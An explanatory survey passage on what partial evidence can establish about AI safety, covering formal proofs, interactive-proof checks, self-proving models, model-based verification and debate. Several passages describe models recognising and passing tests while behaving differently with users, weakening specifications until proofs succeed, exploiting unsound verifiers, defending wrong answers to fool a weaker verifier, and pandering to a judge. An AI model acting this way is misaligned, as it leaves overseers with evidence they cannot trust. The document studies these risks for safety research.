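# Partial Evidence of AI Safety: What Protocols, Certification and Training Can Establish Short of Full Verification

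## What partial evidence of safety is and how to measure its strength

Partial evidence of AI safety makes a safety claim more likely to be true, or proves it only for some inputs or properties, or only under stated assumptions. Examples include test scores, regulators' certificates, outside audits and proofs about one component of a larger system. Full verification, by contrast, is a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification (a precise statement of what it must or must not do) on every input the specification covers. Almost no AI system in use has such a proof, so people deciding whether to run, buy or license a system rely on partial evidence, which varies widely in strength.

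### What a full proof establishes, and why AI systems rarely have one

To verify a program, an engineer uses a formal language to specify what the program should do and to describe how it runs, then proves step by step that the program as described meets the specification. A proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Rocq, checks every step against a small set of rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. A finished proof covers every input in its scope, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried.

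*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) traces formal verification to the 1960s and the work of computer scientists such as Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, and reports that the effort it required kept it rare for decades. Published projects often needed three to ten lines of proof for each line of code, and large ones took experts years. Its use was therefore limited to a narrow range of critical software, such as operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptography. Writing the specification can be slow even before any proving starts. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a mathematical project, a team of experts spent a month translating the statement of a single theorem into Lean.

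Neural networks are harder still to verify, because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training, not chosen by an engineer for reasons that a proof could follow. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Ammann describes systems with neural controllers as too large and too entangled for techniques designed for hand-written programs. Language models also usually pick each word at random from weighted options, so the same question can get a harmless answer once and a harmful one the next time. A specification for such a system therefore has to limit a probability. Ammann's example is an upper bound on the chance of a harmful outcome, compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

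Whether an answer does damage also depends on who reads it and what that person does next, and no formal model contains all of that. Nor does anyone have a specification for "harmful". Engineers can write narrower rules, and the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) lists several for AI agents, including authentication before access and human approval before an irreversible action. A program can check rules like these against a log of what the agent did. But the survey finds a bottleneck, because people deploy agents in far more settings than there are experts to write formal rules for them. For a DNA synthesiser, "never produce a sequence on this list" is a specification, but "never produce a sequence that could hurt someone" would need a model of the human body.

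*Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a keynote at the programming-languages conference PLDI, presents frameworks that certify particular properties of large models, including secure code generation and the risk of catastrophic conversations, with guarantees that generalise better than benchmark scores. It disputes the common view that formal methods are too rigid or too hard to scale for such models. The frameworks would be real progress on the chosen properties, but would leave open everything about the model that nobody has specified.

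### What Claude proved about 123 software libraries

Even a complete, machine-checked proof depends on conditions, which are easy to see in a project from October 2026. Anthropic and its partner Theorem report in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that the language model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from fuzzing, in which a small program feeds a library odd or random inputs and waits for a crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on many libraries. A library that passes has not crashed on the inputs tried so far, and Claude had to prove that it would not crash on any input.

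EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 entry points, the places where fuzz tests feed data into the libraries. The proofs establish that for any input under 64 MB, the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error (such as writing past the end of a block of memory) or the failure of an assertion (a check that programmers put into the code). The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not have covered them all. Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel checked them, and the work took a few weeks. A Russian-language report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the output at about 180 million lines of proof. During this work, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of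 bugs that fuzzing had missed.

The result holds inside a model of a computer. In that model, each program runs as a single thread, with all its code in one file, on a RISC-V chip with a fixed memory budget and a simplified Linux. Most phones and servers use other chips, for which a compiler produces different code. OpenNET lists threads, dynamic linking (loading shared code while the program runs) and misbehaving hardware among the remaining risks. Claude found no proof for some targets. Where it had to patch a library before the proof could be completed, the proof protects only people who install the patch.

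The no-crash property is also narrow. A library that decodes a photograph into the wrong picture and then exits normally satisfies it, as does a login routine that lets everyone in. These errors are logic bugs, which break the implicit rules of how software should work. A no-crash proof does not rule them out. They also rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026).

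Two side projects that OpenNET describes went further. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression tool, conforms to the published standard for its format, which was possible because the standard already existed. For an interpreter of part of the Python language, the team proved agreement with a formal account of how CPython, the usual interpreter, behaves. To check the account itself, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both interpreters. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, leaving more than 850 disagreements, all of them known edge cases. The proof of agreement with the formal account is exact, but the evidence that the account matches the real CPython comes from a sample of programs.

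### The dispute over how far proof can go

Supporters of using proofs more widely start with the guarantee a proof gives. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, argues that proof eliminates entire classes of vulnerabilities, while ordinary security work patches them one at a time, and that this matters more as AI agents act in ways people cannot fully monitor. Ammann adds that AI agents now write software much faster than anyone can check it, so either checking speeds up or people go without the benefits. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that language models are suited to writing proofs despite their mistakes, because the proof checker rejects any nonsense and the model has to try again. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) even claims that machine verification is no longer a burden and is now essential to productivity, though its evidence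 is the experience of one specialist working with a fleet of AI agents.

The sceptics' case is mostly about what surrounds the proof. The essay *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* argues that a proof gives assurance that the implementation meets the specification, but none about how the specification relates to the world. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work in the verification business, make the same point in *The proof is in the spec*. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who used a couple of short prompts to have a Claude model formalise some of the company's code, which led to 16 bug-fixing changes. They write that the bugs were real, but that a run like this does not yet show whether the code is correct, because the bottleneck is now choosing the specification and the model.

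A case from cryptography shows how easily an announcement can suggest more than has been proved. In October 2025 the company Succinct Labs announced a joint effort to verify all the core chips of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. After a bug was discovered in SP1 Hypercube, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the verification had established strong security properties for certain parts of the system.

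*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) raises another objection. If an AI's proof is short enough for a person to inspect, the person could have checked the result informally, and if it is too long, the person ends up trusting the AI after all. The second half is wrong as stated. To rely on the library proofs, people have to trust Rocq's small kernel, but they don't have to trust Claude or read 180 million lines. The paper's other objection, that the specification may be wrong, still holds. Ammann accepts it, writing that as proving scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". For the same reason, *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) urges special care before letting AI work on specifications as well as proofs. A model that writes both can weaken the specification until the proof succeeds.

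So the two camps disagree less than they seem to. The main question is whether people can write and audit specifications for the things they care about. They can for memory errors, but not yet for most of what people fear from a language model, so proof has to be combined with weaker evidence. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) treats the conditions on a proof as a virtue, since a reader can at least inspect them: "Verification does not eliminate partial understanding; it disciplines it." The conditions on weaker evidence should be open to inspection too.

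### Four questions to ask of any evidence

1. Which property does the evidence concern?
2. Which inputs does it cover: this one, the average one, or all of them?
3. What is the chance that it is wrong?
4. What does it assume, and could the system be trying to pass?

For the library proofs, the property is a normal exit, and the inputs are all those under 64 MB at 239 entry points. There is almost no chance of a logical error if Rocq's kernel is sound. The answer to the fourth question is that the model of the computer must match the real one. For a chat model that refuses 98% of the dangerous requests in a test, the property is refusal, as judged by some grader, and the inputs are the requests the testers collected. The fourth question becomes the hardest, because a chat model, unlike a compression library, might try to pass the test and then behave differently with real users.

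The second question separates two kinds of guarantee. A worst-case guarantee holds for every input, while an average-case guarantee holds for inputs drawn from a stated distribution, meaning a mix of cases with given frequencies. Suppose a model errs on one input in a thousand from the mix its testers used. It will make about a thousand errors over a million similar requests, and an attacker who finds one of the bad inputs can send it every time. The error rate can also rise through ordinary changes in use. If no input becomes more than *r* times as common as it was in the test, the error rate can grow at most *r*-fold, so with *r* = 100, one in a thousand can become one in ten. Evidence can also cover just a single input. For example, a checked proof that one answer is right is excellent evidence for that answer but provides no evidence about the model's other answers.

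For the third question, computer scientists have terms they developed for two-party protocols. A prover, usually a powerful and untrusted model, tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier, which can be a program, a person or a smaller model, questions the prover and then accepts or rejects the claim. Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true claim, honestly defended, with high probability. The soundness error is the highest probability that the verifier accepts a false claim, whichever false claim the prover picks and however it argues. A protocol needs both completeness and a low soundness error, because a verifier can achieve perfect completeness by accepting every claim, or a soundness error of zero by rejecting every claim.

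Suppose a friend claims to be able to taste the difference between two wines. You flip a coin in secret, pour one wine or the other according to the result, and ask which it is. If the claim is true, the friend answers correctly every time, so the test is complete. If it is false, the friend can only guess, and passes each round with probability 1/2. After 20 rounds with fresh flips, the soundness error, which is the probability that a false claim passes every round, is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. This guarantee covers the worst case because the randomness comes from your coin, so the bound holds whatever strategy the friend uses. It assumes that the friend cannot see the coin.

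### The likelihood ratio

Most evidence about AI systems comes with no soundness error that anyone can calculate. A cruder measure still applies. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the system is safe than if it is not:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if safe) ÷ P(evidence if unsafe)

If safe models pass a test 95% of the time and unsafe models pass it 50% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.50 = 1.9. Multiplying the odds that the model is safe by this ratio gives the odds after a pass. Someone who thought the model as likely safe as not should move from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 1.9 to 1, a probability of about 66%. Someone who started at 10% should move only to about 17%. A failure is much more informative than a pass here, because its ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.50 = 0.1 cuts the odds tenfold. Ratios from several tests can be multiplied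 in the same way only if the tests are independent, which they often are not.

An unsafe model that recognises the test can behave as a safe one would and pass 95% of the time. When a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested, this is called evaluation awareness, and researchers have measured it in current models.

| Unsafe models that recognise the test | Unsafe models that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability of safety, starting from 50% |
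|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.9 | 66% |
| Half | 72.5% | 1.3 | 57% |
| All | 95% | 1.0 | 50% |

In the last row, the pass is no evidence of safety. The score sheet has the same pass in every row, but the rows differ in how unsafe models behave, which is not on the sheet.

The ratio depends mainly on how often unsafe models pass. If every safe model passed, the ratio would rise only from 1.9 to 2, but if unsafe models passed 5% of the time instead of 50%, it would rise to 19. The pass rate for unsafe models is also harder to measure. Testers can run a test on models they have good reason to trust, but they seldom have models they know to be dangerous in the relevant way. They have to either guess the rate or build dangerous models deliberately and hope that these resemble the ones that go wrong by accident.

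The ratio also depends on the claim. Claude's proofs have an enormous ratio for the claim "this program never crashes on an input under 64 MB", within the modelled computer, because the checker would almost never accept a proof of a false claim. The same kind of proof may have a small ratio for the claim "this library is secure". Suppose, for illustration, that every secure library could get such a proof, and that half of all insecure libraries have only logic bugs and could get one too. The ratio would then be 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2, barely higher than the ratio for the test that half of the unsafe models pass.

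## Answers that come with a checkable proof

The wine test in the previous section is a small interactive proof, an idea that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. An interactive proof gives a reason to believe a particular answer from an untrusted source, which a test score cannot do. If a model gets 90% of algebra problems right, a student who asks it one question cannot tell whether the answer is among the 10% it gets wrong.

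### How an interactive proof works

Both parties start with the same question, and the prover gives an answer. Then the exchange runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends a query, usually one that depends on random numbers it has just drawn.
2. The prover replies.
3. They repeat this for a set number of rounds, and each message can depend on everything sent before it.
4. The verifier accepts or rejects the answer.

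The verifier must be fast. In the standard definition it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Checking must also take less computation than solving, since otherwise the verifier could do the work alone. The prover can have unlimited computing power, so a bound on the soundness error holds even for provers far more capable than the verifier. Completeness requires only one honest prover whose replies convince the verifier of every correct answer.

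In theory, this method applies to a surprisingly wide range of claims. Paradise (2026), in the MIT lecture *Self-Proving Models*, recalls a 1990 theorem that any claim a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, has an interactive proof with a fast verifier. An example is the claim that the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A full winning strategy could be much too long to write down, but a prover could still convince a fast verifier that it exists. However, the prover might need longer than the age of the universe to work out its replies. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, point to narrower classes of problems for which researchers have built proofs where the honest prover is fast too.

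### Checking a matrix product without multiplying

Rūsiņš Freivalds published one of the simplest randomised checks in 1977. It tests a claim that C is the product of two n × n matrices, A and B. The verifier picks a random list r of n zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. The two results always agree if C is correct, and differ with probability at least 1/2 if it is wrong.

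For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The true product has the rows (4, 4) and (10, 8). Suppose the prover claims that the last entry is 9. There are four possible choices of r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (4, 8) | (4, 9) | Fail |
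| (1, 1) | (8, 18) | (8, 19) | Fail |

The wrong answer passes in two cases out of four. To see why no wrong answer can pass more often, let D be the difference AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. Fix every number in r except the j-th. The i-th entry of Dr is then a fixed number, plus the nonzero entry if the j-th number in r is 1. These two possible values are equally likely and differ, so at most one of them is zero, and C passes with probability at most one half. With a fresh random list for each check, a wrong C passes k checks with probability at most 2^-k, which is below one in a million for twenty checks.

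Each check multiplies a matrix by a list three times, which takes about 3n² multiplications of numbers. Computing the whole product by the schoolbook method takes n³. For n = 10,000, twenty checks take 6 billion multiplications, less than 1% of the trillion needed to compute the product.

Better multiplication algorithms narrow this gap, and until recently many researchers expected them to close it almost entirely. In November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the best possible method takes about n^2.25 operations, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Shpilka (2026) had already set out a method that takes about this many operations in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. For large enough matrices, a check that takes about n² operations will therefore always take fewer operations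 than multiplying, though the advantage grows slowly. When n is 10,000, n^2.25 is only ten times n².

The guarantee holds only if the prover commits to C before the verifier draws r. A prover that knew r would be (1, 0) could put any numbers in the second column of C. The check must also use exact arithmetic, because rounding can make a correct product fail.

### Models trained to prove their answers

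Amit, Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum asked whether a language model could learn to be the prover. In their scheme, people write the verifier for one kind of question and prove that its soundness error is at most s. The model answers a question, then replies to the verifier's queries about the answer. Amit and colleagues call a model β-Self-Proving if the verifier accepts with probability at least β on questions drawn from a stated distribution.

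The scheme therefore combines a worst-case guarantee with an average-case one. The verifier's soundness holds for every question, every wrong answer and every model, including one that tries to deceive. The model's success rate β holds only on average, and it can fall sharply if people start asking different kinds of questions. The model would then stop being useful, but the verifier would still catch wrong answers as often as before.

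A β-Self-Proving model is also correct at least β − s of the time. The verifier accepts either a correct answer or a wrong one, and it accepts a wrong one with probability at most s:

β ≤ P(accepted) = P(accepted and correct) + P(accepted and wrong) ≤ P(correct) + s

With β = 0.96 and s = 0.01, the model is right at least 95% of the time. A user who has an accepted answer cares more about the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which by the same reasoning is at most s/β, or about 1% here. But for a poor model that passes only 2% of the time, the bound is 0.01/0.02, so up to half of the accepted answers could be wrong. Repeating the check until s is tiny compared with β fixes this.

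The team proposed two ways to train such a model. The first, Transcript Learning, uses records of conversations in which an honest prover convinced the verifier. The model learns to predict the answer and each of the prover's replies, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The records can come from running an honest prover, if a fast one exists, or from working backwards by choosing a solution and then building a question that it solves. The team acknowledges that working backwards may teach the model the habits of the question generator and make it do worse on other questions.

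Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback does not need an honest prover. The model produces an answer and responds to the verifier's queries. If the verifier accepts, training makes that whole conversation more likely. If it rejects, the attempt has no effect. A model that never succeeds would learn nothing this way, so the team suggests starting with Transcript Learning. They prove that Transcript Learning reaches a high success rate under simplifying conditions that deep neural networks do not generally meet. They leave such a proof for the reinforcement method to future work.

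The experiment used greatest common divisors. For example, the greatest common divisor of 92 and 78 is 2, and a proof consists of the numbers −11 and 13. The verifier checks that 2 divides both 92 and 78 and that −11 × 92 + 13 × 78 = 2. Any number that divides both 92 and 78 also divides that sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 2. A wrong answer can never pass, so the soundness error is zero.

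The team trained small transformers, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none attempted |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

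The model in the last row was also trained on the first steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to compute the proof. It proved more cases than it could have by running only as many steps as its training examples showed. Verifier feedback also helped, but it took four million training iterations, compared with 100,000 for the other methods.

Learning to prove their answers lowered the models' accuracy by about one percentage point. The table also shows that after plain Transcript Learning, the model failed to prove 39.7% of its answers but got only 1.2% wrong, so about 97% of the answers that the verifier rejected were correct. A rejection is therefore only a reason to try again or use another method, even though acceptance is conclusive evidence here that an answer is correct.

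Euclid's algorithm computes greatest common divisors perfectly, so the experiment shows only that a model can learn to prove its answers. The experiment also needed a model dedicated to this one task, and Paradise lists building a single model that can satisfy many verifiers as an open problem. Systems that write proofs in Lean come close to this in practice, because Lean's checker covers a huge range of mathematical statements.

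Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers now use widely to improve language models, follows the same loop of attempt, check and update, but Paradise observes that its verifiers have rarely been provably sound. Without a proof of soundness, a model can learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes. This danger grows when the verifier is itself a trained model, as in the training methods discussed in a later section.

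### When the checker is a person who makes mistakes

The theory so far assumes that the verifier carries out every check correctly, as a program can, but people can get tired and misread things. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out what remains of the guarantee when both parties can fail. In their running example, a conference organiser reviews a schedule that a language model wrote. The model claims that no speaker or room is double-booked. The organiser lists every requirement, draws one at random, and asks the model for the entries that show it holds. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15, a check on Lee fails whatever the model replies, because the organiser compares the reply with the original records.

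The reviewer keeps a running score that starts at 1. Let q be the highest probability that a correctly executed check passes a false claim, and let c be the lowest probability that the person executes a check correctly. If every botched check might pass, a false claim passes a round with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/q̄. The reviewer accepts when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of accepting a false claim, so a tolerance of 5% requires a score of 20. The reviewer rejects if any check fails or the rounds run out.

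Under the first theorem, the reviewer accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however the model adapts its replies. When the claim is false, the score cannot grow on average, just as a gambler's money cannot in a game with no edge. A gambler who starts such a game with £1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The second theorem gives a lower bound on the chance that a true claim is accepted, provided the score can reach its target in time. The bound is the product, over all the rounds, of the chance that the model gives an adequate reply and the chance that the person checks it correctly.

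More rounds of review make it harder for a false claim to get through, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail by accident. The first theorem therefore sets a minimum length for the review, and the second sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, the theorems certify no length.

If one of a schedule's 50 requirements is broken, a random check misses it 98% of the time. A perfect checker needs 149 rounds to reduce the chance of missing it every time to 5%, because 0.98^149 is about 0.049. That is about three times the work of checking all 50. If the checker does each check correctly only 98% of the time, the formula for q̄ raises the number of rounds to 152. At that accuracy, if every mistake makes a good requirement look broken, a flawless schedule has only about a 5% chance of passing 149 rounds.

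The table compares this with other ways of reviewing the same schedule. The columns for a 98% reliable checker show the worst case, in which every slip makes a broken schedule pass or a good schedule fail.

| Method | Checks | Broken schedule accepted, perfect checker | Broken schedule accepted, 98% reliable checker | Good schedule accepted, 98% reliable checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws, repeats allowed | 149 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
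| Random draws, no repeats | 48 | 4% | 5.9% | 38% |
| Every requirement once | 50 | 0% | 2% | 36% |
| Every requirement once, with a second look at any failure | 50 or more | 0% | 4% | 98% |

Random sampling saves almost no work here, since it takes 48 of the 50 checks even when none are repeated. Rechecking failures, which is not part of the protocol, helps the reviewer much more. This works only if the slips are independent, because someone who has misunderstood the time zones will make the same mistake twice.

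Freivalds' check avoids this problem because it does not sample entries. Each random list mixes whole rows of the matrix together, so one wrong entry in a million still shows up half the time. Nobody has such a mixing step for schedules, so a check finds a single conflict only if it looks at the part of the schedule that contains it (some of the protocols in the next section avoid the problem by requiring arguments that one small error cannot overturn). Zhang and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a more extreme example. With 100 requirements and a checker who is right 90% of the time, their method needs 332 passed checks. If the organiser spends only a fifth of the rounds on random draws and uses the rest to follow up suspicions, the number rises to 1,663, because following up suspicions has no guaranteed chance of finding anything.

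Splitting a review into small checks can still help when each check is easy and powerful. In another of their examples, a person has a fixed amount of effort to verify the product of two 20 × 20 matrices. Five rounds of Freivalds' check keep false acceptance below 3.3% and true acceptance above 91%. If the person multiplies the matrices directly, the bound on false acceptance is 6.2%, which misses a 5% target. But the result depends on the team's assumptions about the mental load of each task. When they halve the assumed load of direct multiplication, that method also meets the target.

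Nobody has measured these numbers for people. An average success rate from a user study would not be enough, because the theorems require a minimum level of human reliability against any prover, including one that gives accurate but deliberately confusing replies. The protocol is best read as a calculation of how reliable people would have to be.

### When the checker is a language model

A language model could do the questioning instead of an expert, since it costs much less and does not get tired. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tests this with a protocol called Prover-Verifier Deliberation. One model, the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five short claims. A second model, the verifier, accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the claim it finds weakest. The prover can then defend the claim or change its answer. The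 exchange usually ends within 12 verifier turns.

To answer selectively, the system reports an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. Otherwise, it abstains or passes the question on. Its coverage is the share of questions for which it reports an answer, and its precision is the share of those answers that are right.

GPT-5.4 answered 77.8% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. With GPT-5.4-mini as verifier, the system reported answers to 43% of the questions, and 97.6% of those answers were right. Sedoc and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier, and give a figure of 84.2% right on the 77% of questions where the system reported an answer. The same three researchers' later paper on human reviewers gives 93.5% on 108 of the 198 questions for the same pair, so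 the figures for this pair are less certain than they look.

A strong prover can also achieve high precision with little help from the verifier. Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked by the smaller Flash-Lite, was right on 97.3% of the answers the system reported, but also on 90.7% of the rest. A fairer measure of the verifier is the likelihood ratio of acceptance, which is the rate at which correct answers are accepted divided by the rate at which wrong ones are. Zhang and colleagues provide both rates by counting how often right and wrong first answers were accepted unchanged.

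| Prover and verifier | Questions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 83 of 153 | 2 of 45 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 101 of 151 | 7 of 47 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 109 of 190 | 3 of 8 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 158 of 215 | 110 of 298 | 2.0 |
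| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 24 of 96 | 134 of 417 | 0.8 |

The third ratio rests on only eight wrong answers, and the first on two acceptances, so both are rough. The ratios still differ widely, and the protocol is not the only cause. The Sonnet and Haiku pair gave useful evidence on GPQA Diamond but none on Humanity's Last Exam, a broader and harder set of expert questions. On the 513 of those questions that the teams used, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, though the difference could be chance. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged answers it partly understood and accepted those it could not judge at all. By comparison, twenty rounds of Freivalds' check have a likelihood ratio of at least a million.

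The evidence does not support Sedoc and colleagues' conclusion that the protocol can show, without an answer key, when questions are too hard for its verifier. The warning sign is a gap in accuracy between the answers the system reported and those it withheld, and nobody can calculate that gap without knowing which answers are right. A user with new questions would not know this and would see only which answers were accepted.

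A simpler method also did well in the same study. Sampling eight answers from Sonnet 4.6 and reporting an answer only when all eight agreed gave 91.5% precision at 72% coverage, but took eight model calls instead of the deliberation protocol's three or so. The two methods catch partly different errors. A stricter version of the deliberation protocol, which always opens with a challenge, agreed with the eight-sample method on 107 questions, and 96.3% of those answers were right.

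None of these percentages is a soundness error, which covers the worst question and the cleverest prover. They are averages over a fixed set of questions, and in most of the runs the prover was trying to be right. Zhang and colleagues also tested a deceptive prover by giving Sonnet 4.6 the correct answer and telling it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers, and 18 of 198 when the prover was also told that its verifier was a smaller model. That test covered only two sets of instructions, and a model trained to persuade Haiku might do much better.

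The third reason is that repetition does not help in the same way. Each round of Freivalds' check uses fresh random numbers, so the chance that every round misses an error shrinks quickly. A verifier that does not know some piece of chemistry in the first round will not know it in the tenth, so its errors on that question are correlated. Extra rounds may only give the prover more time to persuade it.

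### Which tasks have a sound checker

A task suits these methods if it has a definite right answer and there is a provable bound on how often the check accepts a wrong one. Many computations qualify, as does any mathematics written out for a proof checker such as Lean. For example, a program can check a claimed factorisation by multiplying the factors and testing that each is prime, and it can check each requirement of a finished timetable against fixed records.

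OpenAI's matrix-multiplication result is an important answer from a model that came with a checkable proof. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) records that outsiders rebuilt the Lean version of the proof and ran it through two separately written checkers, which both accepted it. The audit also found that OpenAI had formalised a second result, about how large a circuit must be to detect repeated items in a list, only for a special kind of network. The checkers confirm only the statement in the Lean file, so a reader still has to compare it with the statement in the paper.

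Other tasks have a checker for only part of the claim. A program can confirm that a quotation appears in a cited document, but not that the document is right. A test suite can run a model's code on chosen inputs and reject it if an output is wrong. But the suite's soundness error is unknown, and can be as high as 1 for code written to pass those tests.

No sound checker exists for much of what people ask language models. Zhang and colleagues exclude preferences, creative work, contested judgements and questions whose evidence is unavailable. Most safety questions also lack a sound checker, because the soundness error for the claim that an answer is harmless is undefined without a specification of harm. The exception is when human judgement supplies the verdict, as in the protocols of the next section.

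## Debate and other protocols for claims that rest on human judgement

Many claims that people would like a model to prove depend on human judgement. For example, a lawyer has to judge whether a contract protects the client, and no program can replace the lawyer. Computer scientists treat such a person as an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings a protocol cannot inspect. A database or a laboratory test can also be an oracle. The verifier can question the oracle, but each question takes time or money, so a useful protocol has to settle a claim with far fewer questions than the whole task would need.

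### Why ordinary interactive proofs fail here

The 1990 theorem that a wide range of claims have interactive proofs relies on algebra. The prover and the verifier translate the computation into polynomials, so that "a and b" becomes a × b and "not a" becomes 1 − a. They can then evaluate these polynomials at any number, not only at 0 and 1. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a single error changes the result almost everywhere, as in Freivalds' matrix check. A check at one random point therefore exposes a false claim with high probability.

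This fails when the computation depends on a lawyer's verdict on each clause of a contract. After the translation, the verifier needs the lawyer's verdict at points that correspond to no clause, so the lawyer has nothing to read.

A result about proofs relativises if it still holds when every party can consult the same black box, or oracle, whatever that oracle is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the 1990 theorem becomes false once computations can consult a black box, so it does not relativise. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, cite the view of the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, that a result about interactive proofs has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

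A cleverer proof with one prover cannot solve the problem in general. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan, which rules out efficient relativising proofs for some computations. The difficult computations are those in which every answer matters. Suppose the claim is that a contract of 1,000 clauses has an even number of unfair ones. Changing one verdict would make a true claim false, and the verifier couldn't detect the change from the other 999 verdicts, so it has to ask about every clause.

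### Debate: a second model looks for the error

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed getting around this obstacle by adding a second prover that argues against the first. Each prover defends a different answer, and a judge reads the arguments and picks the winner. In the recursive form of debate, the first prover splits its claim into smaller claims that together imply it. Its opponent picks one to dispute, the first prover splits that one, and so on until the dispute is about something a person can settle.

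*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. One model submits a large change to a program, and its opponent claims that a particular function returns a wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step. The opponent disputes one step, a call to a library, and the first model cites the library's documentation. The opponent replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge now has to check only which version is in use, without having to understand the rest of the code.

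If each round halves the disputed part, 20 rounds reduce an argument of a million steps to a single step. The opponent has already searched the argument for errors, so one human judgement can settle the whole claim. The person answers only real questions, so the method works with any oracle. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debate covers the same range of claims as the 1990 theorem.

Debate requires strong assumptions about the debaters. Chen and colleagues object that both models need the right incentives and equal ability, and that one of them has to argue for the truth. If the opponent cannot find a false step, or has no reason to expose it, the judge sees an argument that nobody has properly contested.

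The 2018 proposal bases its assumption of truthfulness on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested this premise with four language models on 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. They recorded which side each model took when asked, then had the models debate in front of a weaker model as judge. The models were more persuasive when they defended the side they had first taken. But when another model compared arguments in pairs, it rated those written against the debater's own view as better. These results support the premise only in part. A debater that sincerely believed something false would also have the same advantage as one that believed the truth.

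The same study gives a reason to doubt that one debater will argue for the truth. Carro and colleagues described a judge whose views opposed the models' own opinions, then let the models choose which side to argue. The models tended to choose the side the judge would favour.

A debate's outcome also reflects the judge's mistakes. The theory assumes that the full procedure, with a person answering every question in it, would give a safe answer, and debate only avoids the work of running it. Irving has since written that systematic human error is a weak point of debate, because the full procedure would not remove errors that people make consistently.

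### Arguments whose flaws nobody can find

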